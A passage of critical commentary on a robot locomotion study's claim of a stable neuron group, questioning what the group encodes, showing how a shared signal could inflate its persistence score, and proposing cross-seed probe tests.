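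What the group represents is much less certain. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did not decode any physical variable from it, and the supplement contains no probe for velocity, contact or anything else. The paper leaves ablations to future work. The robot's body, friction and gravity also never changed, and a probe can't be fitted to a constant. A direct test would be to change the length of a leg and check whether this group adjusts more than the others.

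The persistence score may also be high for any large group of similar units. Suppose each unit combines a shared signal with some individual activity, so that any two units have a cosine of 0.8. If a behavior switch replaced all the individual activity but kept the shared signal, every unit before the switch would still have a cosine of 0.8 with every unit after it. The pattern of similarities within the group would barely change, so the persistence score would be about 0.9. The persisting group might then be just many copies of a single signal, such as a joint angle that the policy receives as an input.

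The results from ten seeds show that a stable group forms reliably under this training, but not that it encodes the same thing each time, because the researchers matched only policies from the same run. The robots had identical bodies and sensors, so the researchers could have fed the same observations to all ten networks and matched the groups across seeds. They could then have tested independently trained controllers directly by fitting a velocity probe to the stable group in one network and applying it to the stable group in another.
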